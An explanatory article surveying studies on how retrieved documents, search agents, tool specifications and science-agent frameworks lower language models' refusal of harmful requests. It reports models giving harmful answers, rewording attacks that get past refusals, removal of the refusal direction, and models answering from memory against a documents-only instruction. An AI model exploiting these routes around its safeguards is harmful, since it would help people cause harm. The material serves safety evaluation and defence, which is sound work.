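Nawal and colleagues also tested six commercial or larger models, some newer than those in the Bloomberg study. Pages that opposed the harmful act raised the average score for all six, but by widely varying amounts.

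| Model | Increase in average score (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 |

The three models with the smallest increases refused nearly everything without a page. Claude Sonnet's average score without a page was 1.00, the lowest possible, and adding an opposing page barely changed it. This matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result at Bloomberg. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by more than the eight open models' average increase of 0.45, even though it is newer than most of them. A recent release date or a well-known name doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe when pages are added, so developers would need to test the model they intend to use with their own documents in the prompt.

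## The same harmful questions with four different sets of documents

The Bloomberg team let a retriever choose the passages, so some were close to the subject of the question and others only shared a few words with it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, at the University of Ottawa, chose the documents themselves. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which appeared in September 2026, they put 346 harmful questions to five small open models. They asked each question once with no documents, once with an article containing the answer, once with articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, and once with articles on an unrelated topic. For example, a question about explosives came with an article on blast walls in the on-topic version and one on arboretums in the unrelated version.

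### Building the questions

The researchers adapted a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI tests, into 20 categories, including fraud, hate speech, explosives and self-harm. They left out private information, copyrighted text and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law. They also left out requests to write harmful content, so every question asks for information.

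For each category, the researchers gathered Wikipedia articles and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each one contained specific information, such as materials or steps, that could help someone cause harm. A mere mention of a dangerous subject did not count, and they told the model to reject doubtful cases. For each article that qualified, Claude wrote questions that a real user might type, quoted the passages that answered them and summarised the harmful answer for later grading.

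This produced 987 questions, but 304 of them were about explosives and 135 about cyber-attacks. The experiment therefore used a smaller set with at most 20 questions per category. A few categories had far fewer, including radiological weapons with seven and biological weapons with five.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked whether each set of documents contained the information needed to answer its question. The researchers kept a question only if the verdict was "yes" or "partial" for the answer-bearing article and "no" for the on-topic ones. Of the 346 answer-bearing articles, 200 got a "yes" and 146 a "partial". The unrelated articles came from a pool of harmless ones and were not checked this way.

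### Correct answers to harmful questions

The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so lower figures are better. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with the summary of the harmful answer. It counted responses as correct if they conveyed at least one of the specific facts or one workable method, but not if they only discussed the subject. Two human readers agreed with 95% and 96% of these labels in a sample of 100.

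| Model | No documents | Unrelated | On-topic | Answer-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Gemma-3-12B, from Google, answered 89 of the 346 questions correctly with no documents, 7 with unrelated articles, 30 with on-topic articles and 259 with the answer-bearing article. If each correct answer counts as a bad one, its incidental protection is:

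unrelated articles: 25.7% − 2.0% = 23.7 percentage points

on-topic articles: 25.7% − 8.7% = 17.0 percentage points

answer-bearing article: 25.7% − 74.9% = −49.2 percentage points

The instruction was the same in all three calculations, and only the articles changed. At least 170 of the 259 correct answers were to questions that Gemma had not answered correctly without documents.

Unrelated articles also protected the other models, by 6.1 to 25.1 points, while the answer-bearing article raised their rate of correct harmful answers by 30.6 to 67.0 points. On-topic articles made less difference. Ministral gained 7.2 points of protection and Llama gained 2.1, while Phi-4 lost 2.3 and Qwen lost 1.4. Both losses are small enough to be chance.

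In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested search agents and concluded that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

When given a document containing the answer, the five models answered 82.4% to 91.9% of 1,000 harmless questions correctly, so none of them looked safe just because it read badly, unlike Gemma-7B in the Bloomberg study. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the best readers to give the most harmful answers, but the correlation was negative (−0.70). With only five models, that could easily be chance.

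Llama and Phi-4 gave the harmful answer only about two fifths of the time when the article contained it. Incomplete articles are unlikely to be the main reason. Ministral answered 314 questions correctly with the same articles, so it must have correctly answered at least 114 of the 146 whose article was only a partial match. Llama and Phi-4 therefore had enough information for most of the questions but often did not include it in their answers.

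### Correct but not flagged, flagged but not correct

Safety judges do not flag every correct answer to a harmful question. The researchers ran three judges (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and counted a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. On average across all models and versions, about 24% of responses were correct but only 17.4% were unsafe by this standard.

The researchers read the correct answers that the judges had not flagged and found two main kinds. Some described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the judges probably should have flagged them. In others, the model added a disclaimer. Ministral, for instance, explained propaganda techniques in detail after saying this was for educational purposes only. These unflagged answers affect how the models compare, since Ministral gave the most correct answers with the answer-bearing article, but the judges rated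 Qwen the least safe.

A response can also be unsafe without being correct, because it may give harmful advice that differs from the reference answer. For every model, the rate of responses judged unsafe was highest with the answer-bearing article and lowest with unrelated ones. Compared with no documents, on-topic articles left this rate about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, slightly higher for Phi-4, whose no-documents rate was very low, and clearly higher for Qwen. Gemma's correct answers fell by 17 points with on-topic articles, but harm may have fallen less.

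The three judges flagged similar shares of responses overall, but they disagreed about which subjects were the problem.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Cyber-attacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
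| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| All 20 categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, none of which clearly covers financial crime. A bank that tested its assistant with ShieldGemma alone would conclude that the assistant almost never helped with financial crime. Voting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because when ShieldGemma misses nearly all harm of a given type, a response counts as unsafe only if both of the other judges flag it.

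Compared with giving no documents, giving the models the answer-bearing article generally raised the judged harmfulness of their answers most in technical subjects, such as explosives, drugs, cyber-attacks, and chemical and radiological weapons. The models may have lacked the details that the article supplied. That explanation fits less well for suicide and self-harm, where Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers. On those subjects, the article may have made the models more willing to answer as well as better informed.

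### A different reason for declining

Researchers had already sorted refusals by reason. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), for example, divides them into cases where a model cannot help and cases where it should not. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured how the balance between the two shifts when only the documents change.

The models declined in 4,065 of 6,920 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each refusal by its reason. Refusals because the documents lacked the necessary information generally became more common with on-topic articles and even more common with unrelated ones. The version with unrelated articles also had the fewest harmful answers.

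The count of missing-information refusals is probably too high. When human readers disagreed with the label, they nearly always thought the response was not a refusal. Phi-4, for instance, apologised for having no access to specific documents, offered some "general insights" and went on to answer the question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a stricter rule that would avoid this error. It counts any response that commits to an answer as an attempt, even if the response also contains a refusal. Some replies also don't fit a single label. Gemma declined a question about radioactive contamination, citing both the missing information and ethical guidelines, and the classifier labelled the reply "other".

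The reason a model gives for refusing matters to the person asking. The benchmark contains 40 questions about suicide and self-harm. A safety refusal can acknowledge the danger and suggest where to find help, while a reply that the documents are about gardening offers no help to a person in distress. A refusal that cites missing information can also sound like an invitation to try again. When Qwen received a question about a chemical weapon along with articles on rivers and garden plants, it replied that the articles did not cover the subject and asked the user for more relevant documents.

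It matters to the developer too, because a later change to the documents can remove the reason for declining. Suppose the airline's assistant refuses to explain how to get a forbidden item past security because its passages cover only fares and baggage. If an employee then adds the training manual for security staff, the developer can't assume from the earlier refusal that the assistant will still refuse.

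The effect of that change depended heavily on the model. Ministral's rate of correct harmful answers rose from 0.9% with unrelated articles to 90.7% with the answer-bearing one, so most of its apparent restraint had come from missing information. Phi-4's rate rose from 3.2% to 41.0%. It still did not give the harmful answer to more than half of the questions, which suggests that in many of the cases where it cited missing information, it would have refused anyway.

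The overlap that Son and colleagues found between the two kinds of refusal could produce such replies. They propose that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later. If that holds for prompts with documents, which they did not test, an unrelated article could change the stated reason without changing the decision to refuse.

They also found evidence that the two kinds of refusal are not interchangeable. They trained simple detectors to tell from a model's internal state whether it should refuse a prompt. A detector trained on safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on prompts that the model lacked the knowledge to answer. A detector trained on those prompts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A model's signal that it does not know something is therefore a weak guide to whether it recognises harm.

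### Qwen answers anyway

Qwen shows how a model can note that information is missing and still give a harmful answer. Without documents, it refused to answer the question about a chemical weapon and warned of the danger. With on-topic articles about military hardware, it said that they did not contain the details, but then offered to address the request anyway and listed considerations for carrying it out. With the articles on rivers and garden plants, it said only that they did not contain the details.

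The two sets of articles came with the same instruction, so the instruction cannot explain why Qwen continued with one set and stopped with the other. Neither set contained the answer, so the most likely explanation is that the subject of the on-topic articles prompted the model to use what it had learned in training, as the Bloomberg researchers had suspected. In Nawal and colleagues' study, the model that wrote a bomb threat after reading a page for fire wardens was a larger Qwen model.

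The table of correct answers barely shows this behaviour. Qwen answered about 55 questions correctly without documents and 60 with on-topic articles, while its judged harmfulness rose clearly. Much of the additional harmful material must therefore have differed from the reference answer. Some of it may have been wrong, but a developer can't assume that incorrect advice is harmless.

Models other than Qwen also answered from memory. According to the audit, no on-topic article contained even part of the answer, so nearly all the correct answers in that column must have come from training, even though the models were told to use only the documents. With on-topic articles, Ministral answered 18.8% of questions correctly, Phi-4 12.7% and Gemma 8.7%. With unrelated articles, no model exceeded 3.2%. Qwen was the only model whose judged harmfulness ended well above its no-documents rate.

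This makes it harder to choose a model. Phi-4 was the safest with and without documents, and Llama came second, which supports An and colleagues' view that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. But Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe with either on-topic or answer-bearing articles. The researchers suspect Qwen's training is responsible but did not investigate further.

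### An assistant built on World Bank documents

A real assistant usually has documents that are unrelated to most harmful requests, much like the unrelated articles in the experiment. The United Nations International Computing Centre and EPFL, a Swiss university, tested one such assistant before its public release. It runs on Apertus, an open Swiss model, and answers questions using World Bank reports, project documents and board minutes. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave it 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts.

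HarmBench's own judge flagged 2.19% of the responses, compared with the 31.9% that Apertus's developers had published for the model alone. Incidental protection from the documents probably accounts for much less than the full difference of almost 30 points, because the assistant also had refusal classifiers, which are separate filters for harmful requests. The audit never tested the assistant without the documents.

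The low rate is doubtful because the judge could not process 47.5% of the responses, which were too long. The 2.19% is seven flagged responses out of all 320, so every unprocessed response effectively counted as safe. A second judge that could read them all flagged 12.81%. That figure is also doubtful, because one of the flagged responses answered a request for help with buying undisclosed software flaws by summarising World Bank procurement rules.

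The auditors ran GPT-5 with the same retrieval set-up, and the second judge flagged only 0.31% of its responses. Some of its refusals resembled those in the experiment. When asked for a social media post with a false claim about Donald Trump, Apertus wrote it, but GPT-5 declined, saying that the materials were committee minutes and did not support the claim.

Like Qwen, Apertus sometimes noted that the documents did not cover a question and then answered it anyway. When asked for code to attack a database, it said the documents contained no guidance and then provided a template. It did the same with harmless questions, such as one asking for the name of a character in a British sitcom, for which it invented a name. Of 200 trivia questions unrelated to the World Bank, Apertus declined 35.0% and GPT-5 declined 86.5%. Unrelated documents therefore prevent answers only when the model restricts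 itself to what they contain.

### The instruction changed as well

The prompt told the model to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents, and only the provided documents when it had them. The 23.7 points of protection that Gemma gained from unrelated articles, compared with no documents, therefore combine the effects of the articles and the changed instruction.

The instruction could account for most of this effect. If a model obeys an instruction to answer only from its documents, and those documents are about gardening, it has to decline almost any question, harmful or not. The articles themselves may contribute little. In one published example, one of the three unrelated articles was only 32 characters long. The no-documents prompt may have had the opposite effect, because it told the model to use its own knowledge, which mildly encourages it to answer.

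There is good evidence that the prompt's wording matters when the documents stay fixed. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports that an explicit instruction to abstain helped small models, although prompting alone could not make them resist misleading passages. But An and colleagues found that letting models use their own knowledge as well as the passages barely changed the rate of harmful answers. Their passages were mostly relevant, however, and permission to use memory might matter much more when the documents contain nothing relevant.

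Two more versions of the prompt would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the unrelated articles. One would give the documents-only instruction but leave the document space empty. If Gemma's rate still fell to about 2%, the unrelated articles would have added nothing. The other would supply unrelated articles and allow answers from memory. A rate near 25.7% would again suggest that the instruction caused the drop, and a rate near 2% would show that the articles themselves discourage harmful answers.

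This problem does not affect the differences among the three versions with documents, which are the strongest results in the study. It also does not explain Qwen's increase in judged harmfulness. An instruction to use only the documents should reduce answers from memory, yet Qwen's answers were judged more harmful with on-topic articles than when it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

A smaller problem is that the answer-bearing version always supplied one article, while the on-topic and unrelated versions nearly always supplied three. A real retriever would rarely return the one dangerous article by itself, and other documents might distract the model from it. On the harmless questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 30.2% when the prompt mixed a limited amount of answer-bearing text with distracting documents. The researchers did not try such a mixture with the harmful questions.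 The 74.9% may therefore be closer to the worst case than to what a typical system would produce.

The models are also small. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because sending them these questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. They invited researchers at those companies to run the benchmark instead.

### Why Bloomberg's safe passages did more harm

In the Bloomberg study, adding safe passages raised Llama-3-8B's harmful-answer rate from 0.3% to 7.9%. In the Ottawa study, its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers about as often with on-topic articles as with no documents, or less often. The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has tested those differences one at a time.

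The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Bloomberg used Llama Guard 2, and the Ottawa researchers used a vote of three judges that included Llama Guard 3. The vote flagged more responses than Llama Guard 3 did alone, so it probably wasn't too lenient to detect an increase that Llama Guard would have caught. The general trends were also the same under each judge.

Newer models may have had better safety training for prompts with documents. Four of the five are later members of model families that Bloomberg tested, and the fifth, Qwen, is the one that became clearly less safe. Age alone does not explain Qwen's result, since Qwen-2.5 came out after Llama-3.1. The starting points also differed, and Llama-3-8B, which started at 0.3%, could hardly have become safer, while the newer models had more room to improve. But Mistral-7B v0.3 also had room to improve, and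 its rate rose from 20.5% to 35.0% with safe passages in the Bloomberg study.

The studies also defined a safe document differently. Bloomberg counted a passage as safe unless two models both labelled it harmful, so a safe passage could still contain something useful for the request. The Ottawa audit rejected on-topic articles that contained even part of the answer. An article that passed could still describe weapons at length, but it was less likely to help with the particular question.

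The Ottawa articles may also have been less relevant. Bloomberg's retriever picked the five paragraphs that best matched the words of the question. For one question about incendiary weapons, the Ottawa on-topic set consisted of articles on non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar. If relevance makes a model willing to answer, less relevant articles should have a weaker effect.

The type of question may matter most. Many of Bloomberg's prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a guide or a misleading speech, which a model can build from safe background material. The Ottawa questions ask for particular facts, so a model given on-topic articles must either say that the fact is missing or supply it from memory. The Ottawa benchmark also leaves out specialised advice, although legal and financial advice were among Llama-3-8B's weakest subjects at Bloomberg. The Bloomberg result is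 therefore the more relevant warning for a developer whose assistant drafts reports or letters, even if the assistant's documents contain nothing dangerous.

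## Assistants that search for their own documents

In the tests of harmful questions so far, the model only had to read documents that a retriever or a researcher had chosen. A search agent also decides when to search and writes its own queries, using a search tool described in its prompt. If it refuses fewer harmful requests than the same model on its own, the cause may be the documents, or it may be the tool descriptions, the instruction to search, or the model having already started work on the request.

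A developer needs to know whether the documents an agent finds make it less safe, or whether it is less safe regardless of what it finds. Better control over the documents might fix the first problem, but an agent with the second would be less safe even when its searches found nothing relevant.

### Five models with and without search

Yu and colleagues tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered on its own, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as one that could search the web. The researchers built the web agent twice, once with the software package Agno and once with AutoGen, and both versions used DuckDuckGo. The table shows how often each model refused XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which cover subjects such as violence and fraud.

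| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 85% |

Every model refused less often as an agent. Web search was not consistently worse than Wikipedia, and for Llama it was slightly better. The two versions of Qwen's web agent differed by 27 points even though they shared a model and a search engine, so the software around the model can matter as much as access to the web. (The two packages may also have led Qwen to different pages.)

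An assistant that answers a request it would otherwise have refused can still give a harmless answer. The judge also scored each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is completely harmless. With Wikipedia, Llama's refusals fell by 12 points, but its average score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81. Qwen's average score fell further, from 4.91 to 4.14, with the Agno web agent. Many of the responses that replaced refusals must have been fairly harmless, although a few could be very harmful even with an average this close to the maximum.

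Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 3 in four sizes with Wikipedia. They emphasise that refusal rates fell at every size, but their figures also show the drop shrinking considerably as the models get larger. On XSTest, refusals fell from 99% to 68% for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and from 100% to 94% for the largest, with 27 billion. On SafeArena, which consists of 250 harmful tasks written for web agents, the largest model's refusals still fell from 91% to 70%.

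They also tried safety prompts, which told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a query and to check its answer before giving it. On XSTest, these prompts raised the refusal rate for 11 of the 15 combinations of model and agent, but none returned to the rate of the model alone. Qwen's refusal rate with Wikipedia rose from 68% to 84%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 85% to 76%.

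### One document or the agent around it

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied how Llama-3.2-3B searched Wikipedia. The simplest agent ran one search and read one document. Another ran four rounds of searching and read ten documents in each. The last did the same but used software to improve its queries. On a separate fact-checking test, that software raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7%.

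Most of the drop in refusals occurred with the single document, and adding many more lowered refusals only slightly further. Better queries, if anything, made the agent a little safer, but it was still less safe than the model alone. The researchers concluded that the documents' content was not the main cause and that retrieval had probably changed how the model interpreted its task.

The experiment cannot establish this, because adding the first document also turned the model into an agent, and no version had the tools and instructions without a document. The fact-checking test also shows little about how relevant the documents were to the harmful prompts.

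Another of their results suggests that retrieval does matter. With a retriever that matches by meaning, the same Llama model refused only 68% of XSTest prompts and 36% of SafeArena tasks, compared with 86% and 65% for the ordinary Wikipedia agent. Both agents searched Wikipedia, but their software differed, so the retriever may not account for the whole gap.

### Separating the page from the task

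Nawal and colleagues ran the missing comparisons. For each of eight open models, they kept the requests and web pages the same and changed only how each page reached the model. The researchers supplied each page's address, so the models did not choose their own sources.

Pasting relevant pages into the prompt raised the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.47, and fetching them with a tool instead raised it to 2.66. Pasting alone therefore produced more than three quarters of the increase seen with the tool.

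The timing of the fetch explained much of the rest. In one version, the user first asked the model to fetch the page and made the harmful request only in the next message. The average score fell to 2.44, about the same as with pasted pages, and seven of the eight models improved. Nawal and colleagues call the difference commitment bias, because a model that has already acted on a harmful request seems less likely to refuse it. Adding a message had much less effect when it was only a harmless greeting before the usual request, which lowered the score by 0.10 on average in six models, compared with 0.29 for fetching the page first.

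Unrelated pages did not raise the score but, as in the Ottawa study, the instruction to answer from the documents could explain that. Another of Nawal and colleagues' tests avoids this problem. Six models fetched a Wikipedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request as an ordinary question, with no mention of the article. Their average score was about 1.74, while the same models scored about 1.80 with no tool or page. (Both averages are arithmetic from the published scores, and the sets of requests differ slightly.)

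These models had a tool, had just used it and had a page to read, yet they were no less safe than usual. So for an agent that only reads pages, most of the drop in safety seems to come from having a relevant page, and fetching it in response to the request adds a little more. This could also explain why one document was enough in Yu and colleagues' test. A document found by searching for a harmful subject is likely to be relevant, and nine more on the same subject may change little.

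Fetching the page first also helped with harmless questions, raising average accuracy on a trivia test from 68.5% to 85.0% across seven models. An assistant that answers questions about a page the user has already opened could work this way, but a search agent usually can't because it needs the request to write a query.

### When the model can choose not to search

A search agent can decide not to search, a possible safeguard that an ordinary RAG system lacks. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They gave four open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Each model answered under three conditions: from memory, with Wikipedia passages always added, and as an agent that could search Wikipedia up to three times. The researchers also trained two of the agents to answer factual questions more accurately. The table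 shows harmful-answer rates.

| Model | From memory | Passages always added | Search agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not tested |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, incidental protection was −36.7 percentage points when the software always added passages and −13.0 when the model could choose whether to search. Giving the model this choice avoided much of the safety loss, but not all of it. The 14B model was about as safe when it could choose as when it answered from memory, while the Mistral model lost almost as much safety as it did when passages were always added.

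Training for accuracy made the two smaller Qwen agents more likely to give harmful answers. The training used reinforcement learning: the model tried many answers, and a program rewarded those that matched the correct answer to a factual question. Nothing discouraged harmful answers. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 45.5% to 54.9%, but its harmful-answer rate also rose, from 27.3% to 36.3%. Accuracy training does not always have this effect, since the same model's harmful-answer rate fell to 20.0% with a different training algorithm.

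On StrongREJECT and another set of plainly worded harmful requests, agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they did not search and the most when at least one of their queries was unsafe. This correlation may not be causal, because a model already likely to help with a harmful request is also more likely to search for it.

### Filtering the documents

Zhan and colleagues found that removing unsafe documents lowered the accuracy-trained Qwen-2.5-7B agent's harmful-answer rate only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking unsafe queries worked somewhat better, lowering it to 31.1%. The document filter's small effect suggests that unsafe documents were not the main cause of the harm, which is consistent with the Bloomberg finding that safe passages can also lead to unsafe answers.

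A filter that sees only the document may also let dangerous pages through. Nawal and colleagues ran the safety judge Llama Guard 3 on their saved pages, and it flagged 39.4% of those that directly provided what a harmful request asked for. When it saw the request and the page together, it flagged 88.9%. The rate fell to 42.2% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, so most of the increase came from the harmful request.

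Checking the finished answer was far more effective. With Llama Guard 3 as an output filter, the share of agent responses that were at least partly compliant fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. But the filter's false-alarm rate was 21% to 25%, compared with 7% to 9% for the same models without pages. A developer who adds search may therefore have to accept more false alarms from a filter that worked well before.

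### Rewarding safe queries

Zhan and colleagues' own remedy was to train the agent for accuracy and safety together. They mixed about 79,000 factual questions with about 12,000 potentially harmful requests. The factual questions kept the reward for correct answers. For a harmful request, the reward was, leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting:

reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

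The answer score is −1.5 for a harmful answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. A bare refusal scores higher than a harmful answer, but an answer that explains the law or suggests a safe alternative scores higher still. The query score adds 1 for each safe query and subtracts 3.5 for each unsafe one, with later queries counting slightly less. If someone asks how to track a person secretly, the agent might earn a point by looking up stalking laws and lose points by looking up hidden trackers.

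After this training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 5.8% when the training left out the query score. Its accuracy on trivia was 54.9%, the same as with accuracy training alone. The query score had a large effect for a term with so little weight in the formula, possibly because the training applies it directly to the query, so the model gets feedback on the search as well as on the answer.

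A simpler reward based only on whether the final answer was safe also reached 0.2%, so the query score was not essential for safety. But the safe answers were much less helpful under the simpler reward, averaging 1.61 out of 4, compared with 2.65 under the full reward, which produced answers more useful than a refusal.

The agent became safer partly by searching less. It searched on 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% for the accuracy-trained agent. The training must also have made the model more cautious, because the original model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the requests even without searching.

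The method worked less well on Qwen-2.5-3B, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the requests, down from 63.5%. GPT-OSS-20B both scored the answers during training and judged them in the final test, so an agent trained this way might learn to avoid only the harmful answers that GPT-OSS-20B detects. The searches covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the results may not apply to the open web.

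### The refusal direction

These experiments measure what agents say but don't explain why their refusals weaken. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model, using the refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues had discovered.

As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. A new prompt's refusal score measures how strongly it produces the pattern:

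refusal score = (h · r) / |r|

Strengthening the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model answer harmful ones. Yu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-3B from which someone had removed this direction, and it refused only 6% of XSTest prompts.

Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests that involve using tools and changed each as little as possible to make a harmless version. They found the refusal direction using ordinary chatbot prompts. Then they added the parts of an agent's prompt one by one and checked how well the refusal score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

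| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With instructions for using tools as well | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool specifications as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, but with the specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |

The role description made almost no difference, and the instructions made a small one. The largest drop came from the tool specifications, which list each tool's name, purpose and inputs in JSON, a code-like format. Length was not the main reason, because padding Llama's chatbot prompt to a similar length lowered its figure only to 0.916.

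The format seems to matter more than the content. Rewriting the specifications in plain text restored most of the separation, but keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense did not. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learned during training to associate this format with taking action.

The change also affected behaviour. Llama refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To test whether the agent format was a cause, the researchers kept the prompt the same and adjusted Llama's internal state to cancel the average shift it produces. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool use fell from 95% to 45%. Doubling the adjustment made most of the output unusable.

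Pan and colleagues studied agents that act through tools and did not test retrieved documents. Their results do not fully carry over to agents that only read. Nawal and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B with a tool specification. Its harm score was 1.78 with the specification and an unrelated page, compared with 1.76 with neither. Their agent could only fetch pages, and the harm was in what it wrote, whereas in Pan and colleagues' tests the harm came from using the tools. Tool specifications may therefore be more dangerous for an assistant that can send emails or make payments than for one that only looks things up.

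The finding led to a safeguard. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request with the tools described in plain text and decides whether it is safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks, from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with the tools in their usual format raised it to 45.0%. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, refusing more often with the usual format (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%), but plain text gave it better overall accuracy once harmless tasks were included.

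### Science agents

Specialised agents give a model much more than a search tool. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested five systems built for chemistry and biology, which combine a model with scientific tools, instructions and a set way of working. They ran four OpenAI models in each system and gave them 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three tries, without any attempt to trick the model.

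| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request counts for 2 points, so the small differences mean little. The large ones show that the same model can be safe in one system and unsafe in another. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one request in STELLA and to 36 in DrugAgent. Greater scientific ability does not explain the higher number in DrugAgent, because DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, while STELLA raised it to 76%.

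GPT-6-Luna's low rates don't come from consistent refusals. On its own, it explicitly refused only 46.0% of the requests. Three of the systems raised this to between 57% and 65%, and DrugAgent lowered it to 8.7% without increasing harmful answers. A response that doesn't refuse can still be too incomplete or wrong to help, but Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain reliable protection as models improve.

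The researchers did not establish which part of each system caused the increase in harmful answers. Their closest evidence comes from a separate test in which another program kept rewording the requests to get past refusals. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna each gave harmful answers to 2% of requests on their own. Within Biomni, the rate was 56% with GPT-5.5 and 28% with GPT-6-Luna. After the researchers switched off Biomni's tools, the rates were 60% and 22%, so most of the increase remained. This suggests that Biomni's instructions and way of working caused most of it, although removing the tools may also have changed how the rest of the system behaved.

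### Commercial models and a live product

Most of the search experiments used small open models, which seem more willing to search for harmful material than commercial ones. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests, an instruction to consult the web and an optional tool for fetching pages. Qwen2.5-3B used the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 8.1% and o4-mini for 1.4%. The researchers recorded only whether each model tried to fetch a page, so a model may have tried and then refused the request.

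The timing of the fetch also affected some commercial models. With pages that opposed the harmful act, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied at least partly with 11.7% of requests when it fetched the page in response to the request, and with 4.3% when it had fetched the page beforehand. Fetching beforehand also lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, from 17.1% to 8.5%, but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 23.1% to 32.7%, so it is not a safe default for every model.

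Yu and colleagues also tested a live product, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can search and use many other tools. It refused 79% of XSTest prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Yu and colleagues do not name that model in the comparison, so the difference may partly reflect a different model rather than search. Operator's other tools may also have contributed.

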